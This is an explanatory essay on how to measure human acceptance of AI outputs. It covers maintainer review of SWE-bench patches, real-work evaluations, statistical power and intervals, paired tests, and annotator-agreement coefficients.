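In all these studies, the annotators judged outputs that nobody intended to use. At work, a person who has to put the output into a product or send it to a client may reject a correct answer for reasons that weren't in the instruction.

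METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program runs tests to check whether the patch solves the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects whether they would merge such patches into the official code.

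The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. The tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. Maintainers found a valid patch among the failures for only one of the 27 problems involved. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from, but did tell them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual checks themselves.

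The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human programmers had written and that the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68% of these, although on average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable. They rejected at least a sixth of the human patches despite rating them 80% or more. This baseline shows that experienced reviewers also reject a good deal of finished human work, so a rejected AI patch is not necessarily a failure of the model.

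METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance ratio by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. This is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction with a false rejection rate of 32% and a false acceptance rate of zero. Assuming no false acceptances favours the models, because if maintainers accepted 5% of the patches they should have rejected, the corrected score would be 46%. The correction also assumes that every human patch deserved to be merged, though some projects may have raised their standards since.

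Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the test-based score was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge score and 35 points higher than the unadjusted one. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so these figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR also notes that the models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems.

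Maintainers gave a reason for each rejection, and these reasons show improvement even among rejected patches. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality, for example because they ignored the project's style. A developer could repair a patch like that much more easily than one that didn't solve the problem.

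Epoch AI, a research group, has taken a similar approach by testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades the models by the standards it expects of human work. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

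A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the successors of those two. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings.

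A model can average 82% and still have a success rate of zero, because the average gives partial credit when the model does most of a task well but falls short somewhere. Whether work passes also depends on the standard used. Two Claude models' analysis of a data centre reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor, although it failed by another standard.

Two evaluations from 2025 define success by comparison with a person's work. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's output with that of an expert in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, evaluators decide whether a client would accept a model's work on a freelance project as at least as good as the freelancer's. These comparisons don't establish whether the model's work is usable, because a model can equal a poor human effort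 with work that no client should accept, or lose to an excellent one with adequate work. The maintainers' rejection of 32% of the human patches suggests that the first case may be fairly common in some fields.

### Why these verdicts do not share a scale

It might seem that "good enough to use" is just a stricter version of "correct", and that a reader could convert one ratio into the other by subtracting a fixed amount. This fails because models differ in how many of their outputs are correct but not usable. Suppose two models each produce 100 outputs:

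| | Usable as it stands | Correct but needs more work | Wrong | Accepted as correct | Accepted for use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| Model Y | 40 | 45 | 15 | 85% | 40% |

Model Y is well ahead on correctness but behind on usability. You can't calculate either column on the right from the other without the size of the middle group, which a study that records only one verdict per output doesn't report. Someone with time to revise the outputs would probably choose Y, while someone who needs to send them out unread would choose X.

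Usability isn't always a stricter standard than correctness, so the outputs people accept for use aren't always a subset of the correct ones. An email with a small factual error may be good enough to send, even though an annotator with an answer key would mark it wrong.

The designs also differ in what counts as a mistake by the judge. If a question has a right answer, an annotator who rejects that answer has made an error, and researchers can estimate how often this happens. When a maintainer declines a patch because of its style, there may be no single right decision, since another maintainer of the same project might reasonably merge it. The false rejection rate then partly measures how much standards vary between people. METR adds that these standards may shift as AI writes more of the code, in which case the same patch could get a different verdict a few years later.

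To compare two standards, researchers need to apply both to the same outputs, as METR did with tests and maintainers. Comparing a 42% average from *MUFFIN* with an 82% average from Epoch would be meaningless, even if the same model had produced both, because the tasks differ. The first figure is also a share of accepted outputs, while the second includes credit for unfinished work.

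## How many outputs must be judged

On SuperNI-Test, the volunteers in *MUFFIN* accepted 56.5% of the MUFFIN-tuned model's outputs and 50.5% of those from the best of the eight other models compared. Both percentages come from a sample of 200 instances out of as many as 11,900, and a different sample would have given somewhat different results. With so few instances, a six-point gap is weak evidence that one model is better, although the MUFFIN-tuned model's lead on all four benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance.

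### The uncertainty in a single ratio

The standard error of an acceptance ratio measures how far the ratio typically moves from one random sample to the next. For an observed ratio *p̂* based on *n* judged outputs, it is

SE = √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

With 113 of 200 outputs accepted, the acceptance ratio is 56.5% and its standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the ratio, from 49.6% to 63.4%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving it takes four times as many outputs.

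This simple interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely if a model answers every question correctly, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

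They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It contains every true ratio that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true ratio instead of the observed one. The first two rows below are results from *MUFFIN*, the second being its weakest baseline on SuperNI-Test, and the third is hypothetical.

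| Accepted | Ratio | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 of 200 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 49.6–63.2% |
| 12 of 200 | 6.0% | 2.7–9.3% | 3.5–10.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 100–100% | 84–100% |

With 200 outputs and a ratio near one half, the choice of interval hardly matters. The Wilson interval is much better for very small samples and for models that nearly always succeed or fail. Neither interval accounts for wrong verdicts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

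### Testing the margins in *MUFFIN*

If two ratios come from independent samples, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On SuperNI-Test, that standard error is 5.0 points, so the six-point gap is 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −4 to +16 points.

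The best baseline differs between benchmarks. Each baseline in the table is named after its training dataset (Dynosaur is a set of instructions generated for existing language datasets).

| Benchmark | Best baseline | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperNI-Test | Unnatural Instructions | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | Dynosaur | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
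| T0-Eval | Self-Instruct | −0.5 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| BBH | Self-Instruct | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Average of all four | Self-Instruct | 7.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the models are equal. The gap doesn't come close to that threshold on any of the four benchmarks, but the average gap exceeds it and would occur by chance in only about one in 500 evaluations.

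Most of the overall lead of 59 accepted outputs comes from two benchmarks, SuperNI-Test (35) and MMLU (22). The data support the claim that the MUFFIN-tuned model beats the *Self-Instruct*-tuned one on this mix of tasks, but not the claim that it beats the best baseline on any single benchmark.

Even the overall result depends on the volunteers being equally strict. If the volunteer who judged the MUFFIN-tuned model was more lenient and accepted 3 extra outputs in every 100, that model's lead shrinks from 3.1 to 1.8 standard errors.

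### How large a gap 200 outputs can detect

Before collecting any verdicts, an evaluator can calculate the power of the comparison, which is the probability of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. A common target is 80%. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and for this to happen 80% of the time the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With independent samples, the number of outputs per model is therefore

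*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true ratios and δ is the gap between them. For ratios near one half, the formula gives:

| True gap | Outputs needed per model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 14 points | about 200 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 6 points | about 1,100 |
| 3 points | about 4,400 |

An evaluation with 200 outputs per model would detect a real six-point gap only 22% of the time. So the lack of a significant result on SuperNI-Test is no evidence that the two models are equal.

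Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. With a standard error of 5 points, an observed gap must be at least 9.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 6 points, every significant result would therefore overstate it by more than half. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn that this exaggeration can mislead a field if researchers publish mainly their significant findings.

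Card and colleagues also collected 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline from human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. All of them used graded ratings. Annotators rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%, so *MUFFIN*'s sample is fairly large by the standards of that conference.

Card and colleagues then simulated such experiments, allowing for differences between raters and between items. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, had too little statistical power unless the models differed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple comparison of acceptance ratios with 100 outputs per model has a similar limit of 20 percentage points. Even when the simulations assumed fairly consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item.

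### Using the same instances for both models

The calculations so far treat the two samples as independent, but *MUFFIN*'s models answered the same instances. Some instances are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and a paired test removes this shared variation. McNemar's test does so by looking only at the instances on which the two verdicts differ. If annotators accept only model A's output on *b* instances and only model B's on *c*, then

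*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A six-point gap on 200 instances means that *b* − *c* = 12. How convincing this is depends on the total number of disagreements:

| Disagreements | Only A accepted | Only B accepted | *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | 2.2 |

The first row corresponds to independent samples, since two models with unrelated successes would get different verdicts on about half of the instances. With only 30 disagreements, the same two acceptance ratios are significantly different. For SuperNI-Test, the difference would be significant with about 37 disagreements or fewer.

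Pairing can therefore save a lot of annotation. To detect a six-point gap with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 1,100 instances if the verdicts differ on half of them, 650 if they differ on 30%, and 325 if they differ on 15%.

With few disagreements, an exact test is safer than the formula for *z*. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with 20 instances, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and introduces one. If each of the nine disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time, whereas the formula for *z* gives 2.0%. The test does not use the 11 instances on which the methods agree.

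Published tables of acceptance ratios rarely include the number of disagreements, and *MUFFIN*'s doesn't. Readers can't work it out from the ratios, which on SuperNI-Test are consistent with anywhere from 12 to 186 disagreements. The overall lead of 59 outputs is statistically significant whatever the number. The two models had 609 accepted outputs in total, so there were at most 609 disagreements, and even that many would give a *z* of 2.4.

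*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) is an example of better reporting because it lists both counts, *b* and *c*, for pairs of models with similar scores on automatically graded benchmarks. Readers can use the counts to check the results themselves. For one pair, the approximate test gives a probability of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, which fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold. Another pair split its 241 disagreements 121 to 120, a difference too small for any realistic sample to separate the two models. An evaluator who has collected human verdicts can publish the same two counts without collecting more data.

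Pairing controls for the difficulty of the instances, but the volunteers who judged one model may still have been stricter than those who judged another. The pairwise comparisons in *MUFFIN* avoid this problem. The same formula applies to them, with wins and losses replacing *b* and *c* and ties left out. On SuperNI-Test, the MUFFIN-tuned model had 63 wins and 40 losses against the model tuned on Unnatural Instructions. This gives a *z* of 2.3, which is significant, although the gap in the two models' acceptance ratios was not.

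The pattern reverses in the comparison with the *Self-Instruct*-tuned model on SuperNI-Test. The acceptance ratios differ by 17.5 points, or 3.6 standard errors, but the preferences split 94 to 83, for a *z* of only 0.8. This conflict could be due to chance, since the two margins differ by 12 points with a standard error of about 8, or to different standards among the volunteers. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

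### More instances or more answers per instance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. Miller's sample-size formula separates variation due to the choice of questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. In an example without the second kind of variation, a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. Miller therefore suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

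That figure is too optimistic for human verdicts on single answers because it assumes that each question has a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability the model gives to the right option. With one yes-or-no result per question, Miller's allowance for random answers raises the requirement to about 3,900 questions. Under these conditions, 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points.

Asking each model every question ten times reduces the detectable gap to 7.5 points. This option is attractive when a program scores the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that regenerating answers usually adds more noise than choosing questions does. But people would have to judge 1,980 outputs per model, and if they judged one answer to each of 1,980 different questions instead, they could detect a gap of 4.2 points. When annotators' time is the main constraint, it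 is better to judge new questions, and repeated answers make sense mainly when no more questions are available.

Repeated answers would probably have added nothing to *MUFFIN*'s results. Most benchmarks in its automatic evaluation used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time.

### Instances that come from the same task

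If a model misunderstands one task, it may fail on every instance of it, so ten instances from one task carry less information than ten from different tasks. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of instances per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent instances that would be equally informative.

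Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a model's score varies between samples when the problems share templates. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions with different details. The score typically varied by 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals didn't widen to reflect the extra variation, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

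Groups can have a much smaller effect than that. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04 between tasks from the same software project, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

*MUFFIN* drew its instances at random from each benchmark, so the ordinary standard error is right for a model's acceptance ratio on that benchmark, but too small for a claim about other tasks of the same kind.

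The problem is worst for T0-Eval, whose 82 datasets cover only six types of task. A sample of 200 instances has about 33 of each type. If ρ were 0.04, as in Qiu's software projects, the 200 would be only as informative as about 88 independent instances. SuperNI-Test has 119 tasks, so few instances in the sample share a task, and even a ρ of 0.3 would raise the standard error by only about 22%.

When comparing two models, the relevant ρ is the one for the difference between their verdicts. This may be smaller than the ρ for either model alone, because a task that both models fail doesn't affect the difference.

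### Picking the best of several baselines

*MUFFIN* compares its model with the highest of eight baseline ratios. The highest of several noisy ratios is usually an overestimate. If all eight baselines had a true acceptance ratio of 34%, the highest measured ratio would average about 39% in samples of 200.

The effect is smaller here because the real baselines weren't equally good. It also makes the MUFFIN-tuned model's lead over the apparent best baseline look smaller than it probably is. But when someone picks the top model from a table and uses its score to predict how well it will do next time, the prediction tends to be too high.

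Testing many gaps also raises the risk that some will look significant by chance. Eight baselines on four benchmarks allow 32 comparisons, and with a 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if all the models were equal. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons of the overall average, a gap must exceed 2.7 standard errors to count as significant. The MUFFIN-tuned model's lead of 3.1 over the closest baseline passes this test, as do its larger leads over the other seven.

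The 12 pairwise comparisons look less uniform under the same treatment. Of the MUFFIN-tuned model's 11 wins, only six are significant when tested individually, and only four after correction. Its one loss isn't significant.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by naming their main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* (2026), a study of how models handle false information in a prompt, names one test as primary and labels the rest exploratory because it doesn't correct for the number of tests. It also reports how many disagreements each paired test is based on.

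### Choosing instances that separate the models

Agreements contribute nothing to a paired test, so paying people to judge them seems wasteful. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed sending annotators the most informative prompts first. Their method compares the probabilities that two models assign to the tokens of their own answers and ranks the prompts with the largest differences first.

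The method worked well for comparing two sizes of Flan-T5, where the top fifth of prompts produced about 55% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of Dolly, the better version of the method reduced ties by 22%. The gains mostly disappeared when Boubdir and colleagues compared the larger Flan-T5 with the larger Dolly. One version cut ties by about 10%, and the other slightly increased them.

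Selecting instances to reduce ties can help establish which of two models people prefer, but it would distort an acceptance ratio. Suppose that, out of 1,000 instances, both models succeed on 500, both fail on 300, only A succeeds on 120 and only B on 80. Their true ratios are 62% and 58%. An evaluator who selected only the 200 disagreements would report 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points instead of four. The evaluator would report the same ratios if both models had failed on 700 instances and both had succeeded on 100.

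Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent areas where the models behave alike, and they intend it to prioritise prompts within a budget, not to exclude any. Even the ranking of the models may be less accurate if the selection favours prompts of a kind that one model handles well.

Judging more outputs doesn't remove this kind of bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this using conversations whose users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. They recommend random sampling with known selection probabilities. An evaluator could still select some kinds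 of instance more often if the analysis gives them correspondingly less weight.

Selecting outputs carefully instead of at random also brings only modest savings once the sample is reasonably large. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) obtained the same ranking of translation systems with about 70% of the annotations that random selection needed. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested several selection methods on automatically scored benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH. Careful selection helped when the sample had about 10 instances, but at about 250 a random sample did roughly as well.

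At that size, Yauney and colleagues could usually rank models whose accuracies differed by as little as 2 points. This is far below the 14-point limit for 200 outputs, mostly because their standard of proof was lower. They required only that the better model come out ahead 80% of the time, with no test of significance. Their models also answered the same instances. If two models' results differ on a fifth of 250 instances, the better one will lead 80% of the time when the true gap is about 2.4 points. A random sample of 200 or 250 is therefore often enough for a sensible guess about which model is better, but far too small to demonstrate a lead of a few points.

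## How far annotators agree

Most outputs in *MUFFIN* had only one judge, but *Self-Instruct* and the Tülu study by Wang and colleagues both collected second judgments, which give a rough idea of how much careful judges disagree.

### Verdicts, grades and preferences

*Self-Instruct* reports a Cohen's kappa between its two evaluators of about 0.58 on the four grades and 0.75 after merging them into acceptable and unacceptable. Merging grades can't add disagreements, but it raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa doesn't have to rise. If the evaluators had disagreed mostly about B and C, kappa would probably have fallen. They evidently found the line between acceptable and unacceptable easier to draw than at least one of the finer ones. The Spearman correlation between their grades, which measures how similarly they ranked the outputs, was 0.81, so most of their disagreements were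 probably between neighbouring grades.

Other evaluations may not reach a kappa of 0.75. These two annotators had written the instructions and agreed on how to apply the grades, and they could see a target answer. They also judged models of very different quality, including an untuned GPT-3 that could barely follow instructions. Annotators can easily agree that repetitive nonsense is unacceptable, so kappa would probably be lower on the outputs of a single good model.

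In the Tülu study, two annotators judged each of about 120 pairs of outputs. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an output was acceptable. Their agreement score on which output was more helpful was 0.72. To calculate this score, Wang and colleagues merged "clearly better" with "slightly better" and gave half a point when only one annotator chose a tie.

The two numbers aren't on the same scale, so they don't show that yes-or-no verdicts are more reliable than preferences. Suppose annotators prefer each output 40% of the time and call the other 20% ties. Choosing at random at those rates would score 0.52, so the agreement beyond chance on preferences would be (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The corresponding figure for acceptance could be well above or well below 0.42, depending on how many outputs the annotators accepted.

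The sample is also small, with about 240 pairs of verdicts on acceptability, so the 95% interval around 84% runs from roughly 79% to 89%. None of the examples judged twice involved the large model tuned only on human-written data, so the agreement figures don't cover one of the study's three comparisons. Wang and colleagues warn that the judgements are highly subjective and that earlier evaluations with few examples may be unreliable.

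Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, made a more direct comparison. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 instances, each with two responses from a language model. The annotators rated every response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which response in each pair was better and by how much. The same two people judged each instance in both formats.

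Agreement was similar for ratings and preferences. Weighted kappa, which treats larger gaps as worse disagreements, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. Annotators' preferences matched 59% of the time when they stated them directly and 54% when the researchers inferred them from each person's two ratings. These results are evidence against the common belief that preferences are easier to agree on than individual judgements, although the study used a five-point scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts.

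### High acceptance rates and chance agreement

The same raw agreement can mean very different things. In each row below, two annotators agree on 84 of 100 outputs, and each accepts as many outputs as the other.

| Accepted by each annotator | Both accept | Both reject | They disagree | Cohen's κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 42 | 42 | 16 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 82 | 2 | 16 | 0.11 |

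In the last row, each annotator rejects ten outputs, but only two outputs are rejected by both. They still agree on 84% of the outputs because both accept most of them. A developer who wanted to know which outputs the model got wrong would get two very different lists.

The 84% in the Tülu study could belong to any of these rows. The acceptability verdicts are public, and AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation*, a page from a Stanford laboratory, presents them by model. A reader could use them to calculate the acceptance rates and narrow the range.

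Kappa can also fall without the annotators getting worse. Suppose two people each give the wrong verdict on 10% of outputs, independently of each other and regardless of whether the output is correct. They will agree on 82% of outputs whatever model they judge. If half of the model's outputs are correct, kappa is 0.64, but if 95% are correct, it is only 0.25. Annotators who have a low kappa on a strong recent model might therefore have had a respectable one on a weaker model.

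Studies with more than two annotators often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some judged only part of the outputs, and it can count A against D as a larger disagreement than A against B. Dsouza and Kovatchev chose it to combine four labels per instance because Cohen's kappa compares only two annotators and researchers don't usually apply Fleiss' kappa to ordered categories. For two annotators giving yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is usually close to kappa and has the same weakness. Alpha is 0.12 in the last row of the table.

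Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to high acceptance rates. It has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of outputs that the annotators accept. This quantity shrinks as acceptance approaches 100%, while the chance agreement in kappa grows. For the three rows of the table, AC1 is 0.68, 0.76 and 0.80.

However, AC1 can be high even when annotators ignore the outputs. Two people who accepted 90% of outputs at random would agree 82% of the time. Kappa would correctly be 0, but AC1 would be 0.78. Neither coefficient is a good substitute for publishing how many outputs both annotators accepted, both rejected, and only one accepted. Readers can use those counts to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

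### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the instructions didn't cover the case, because their standards differ, or because the question has no single answer. An agreement coefficient combines disagreements from all four causes into one number, although each cause needs a different remedy.

Disagreements caused by slips and technical faults are the easiest to fix. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models assess their own limits, includes a check of its automatically assigned labels. One author reviewed 420 and disagreed with 42, but only one of those was a labelling error. In one experiment, all 35 disagreements arose because the software had misread the model's response. Five people then checked 600 items independently and were unanimous on 85.5%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.851. Such high agreement is more plausible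 when people make a narrow check of a label than when they judge an open-ended answer.

People are also inconsistent with themselves. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the preference implied by a person's ratings matched the one they stated directly only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and outright reversals made up about 12%. Asking annotators to judge a few outputs twice would show how much of the disagreement between them comes from this inconsistency, which limits how reliably two people can agree.

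When instructions are unclear, annotators invent their own rules. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately asked for ratings of "quality" without defining it, because they wanted a range of interpretations. This probably lowered their agreement figures. In an acceptance study, adding one sentence to the annotators' instructions could settle whether "The first statement makes less sense" is acceptable when the model was asked for "first" or "second". If agreement then rises, the unclear instructions were causing some of the disagreement.

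Annotators can apply different standards even when they have clear instructions and good training. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations as major or minor. Different translators' scores for the same texts often had different distributions. After looking through the data, the researchers thought the translators were generally doing the task correctly, but that some were harsher and rated errors as major that others considered minor.

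The direction of the disagreements helps identify this cause. If two annotators disagree on 16 outputs in 100 and each is stricter on eight, their acceptance ratios are equal. If one of them is stricter on all 16, the ratios differ by 16 percentage points. Raw agreement is 84% in both cases, so two annotators can agree on most outputs and still report different ratios.

Some questions have no single answer, particularly when two responses are about equally good. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six people to compare the same 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, which tends to make agreement look better. Alpha for the other five was still only 0.47.

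Annotators chose a tie about 23% of the time, but 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. When neither annotator chose a tie, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68. Someone who calls two answers equal and someone who slightly prefers one may see almost the same thing and differ only in how large a difference must be to count. Acceptance verdicts have no middle option, so when annotators differ in a similar way over a borderline output, one accepts it and the other rejects it.

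Dsouza and Kovatchev examined whether disagreement comes mainly from the instances or from the way researchers ask about them. They called an instance ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of preferences. Instances that are inherently hard to judge should be ambiguous in both formats, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the disagreement in one format also correlated at just 0.2 with its size in the other. They concluded that disagreement depends more on the task format and the annotators than on the individual instance.

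The evidence supports this, but less strongly than it first appears. The overlap is higher than the roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance, so the instances play some part. Annotators' inconsistency from one session to the next would also lower the overlap, even if the instances were ambiguous. Two annotators will also miss many questions that divide people, because they will agree half the time even when opinion is evenly split.

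Discarding disputed instances is a poor solution to disagreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed instances with scores three or more points apart, weighted kappa for the ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.70. Removing the largest disagreements raises agreement almost automatically, so the increase is weak evidence for their view that the remaining data are of high quality. An acceptance ratio calculated this way would also leave out borderline outputs, which may be more common for some models than for others.

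High agreement can also come from shared biases. The same study used small language models, all now obsolete, to choose between the responses. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with a weighted kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people. A team of annotators with the same training and background might likewise agree closely on verdicts that others would dispute.

### More outputs or more annotators per output

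A team that can afford 600 verdicts could have three people judge each of 200 outputs, or have one person judge each of 600. If each verdict comes from a randomly chosen annotator, the variance of the acceptance ratio (its squared standard error) is

variance = *V*₁/*N* + *V*₂/(*NK*)

where *N* is the number of outputs and *K* the number of annotators per output. *V*₁ measures how much the outputs differ in the share of people who would accept them, and *V*₂ how much people differ over the same output. A larger *N* reduces both terms, but a larger *K* reduces only the second. Suppose people accept half the outputs overall and two randomly chosen annotators agree 84% of the time. *V*₁ is then 0.17 and *V*₂ is 0.08.

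| Design | Verdicts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 outputs, one annotator each | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 outputs, three annotators each | 600 | 3.1 points |
| 600 outputs, one annotator each | 600 | 2.0 points |

Tripling the number of outputs nearly halves the error, while tripling the annotators per output barely reduces it. It still helps to divide the outputs among several people. If annotators' overall acceptance rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, a ratio from one person has an extra error of about 5 points, however many outputs that person reads. Dividing the outputs among five people reduces this extra error to about 2.2 points, with each output still judged only once.

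Riley and colleagues found the same advantage in real data. With a fixed number of ratings, one rating per document consistently gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, with three translators judging each document, and drew subsets to simulate repeated studies. They measured stability by how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another.

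Their data also show how individual disagreements can average out. For English to Chinese, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two translators' orderings of the systems averaged only 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents both had judged. However, the translators were experienced professionals and the study concerned rankings, so it doesn't establish how many people are needed to estimate an absolute acceptance ratio.

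Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They used five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations, to simulate comparisons between two models. One simulated model gave labels in the same proportions as people did, and the other's labels contained added noise. The researchers varied the number of items and responses per item, and measured how reliably a statistical test could tell the models apart.

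For every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the metric. Extra raters help less with accuracy, which compares only the most common label, than with metrics that compare the full distribution of responses.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. An acceptance ratio is an average over outputs, so one verdict on each of many outputs is enough to estimate it well. Pandita's group wanted to know how opinion divides on each item, which requires several verdicts per item. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give the expected squared error in an item's distribution of labels as *J*/*m*, where *m* is the number of independent labels per item and *J*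 is larger for items that divide people more. If 60% of people would accept an output, the measured share has a standard error of 28 percentage points with three annotators, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

This explains why recommendations for the number of ratings per item vary so much. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that up to 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible on a fixed budget, and that several existing datasets with multiple responses per item still have too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number rises further when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. On one metric, it rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of possibly toxic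 comments. By contrast, *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace a human annotator, needs only three annotations per item and about 100 items.

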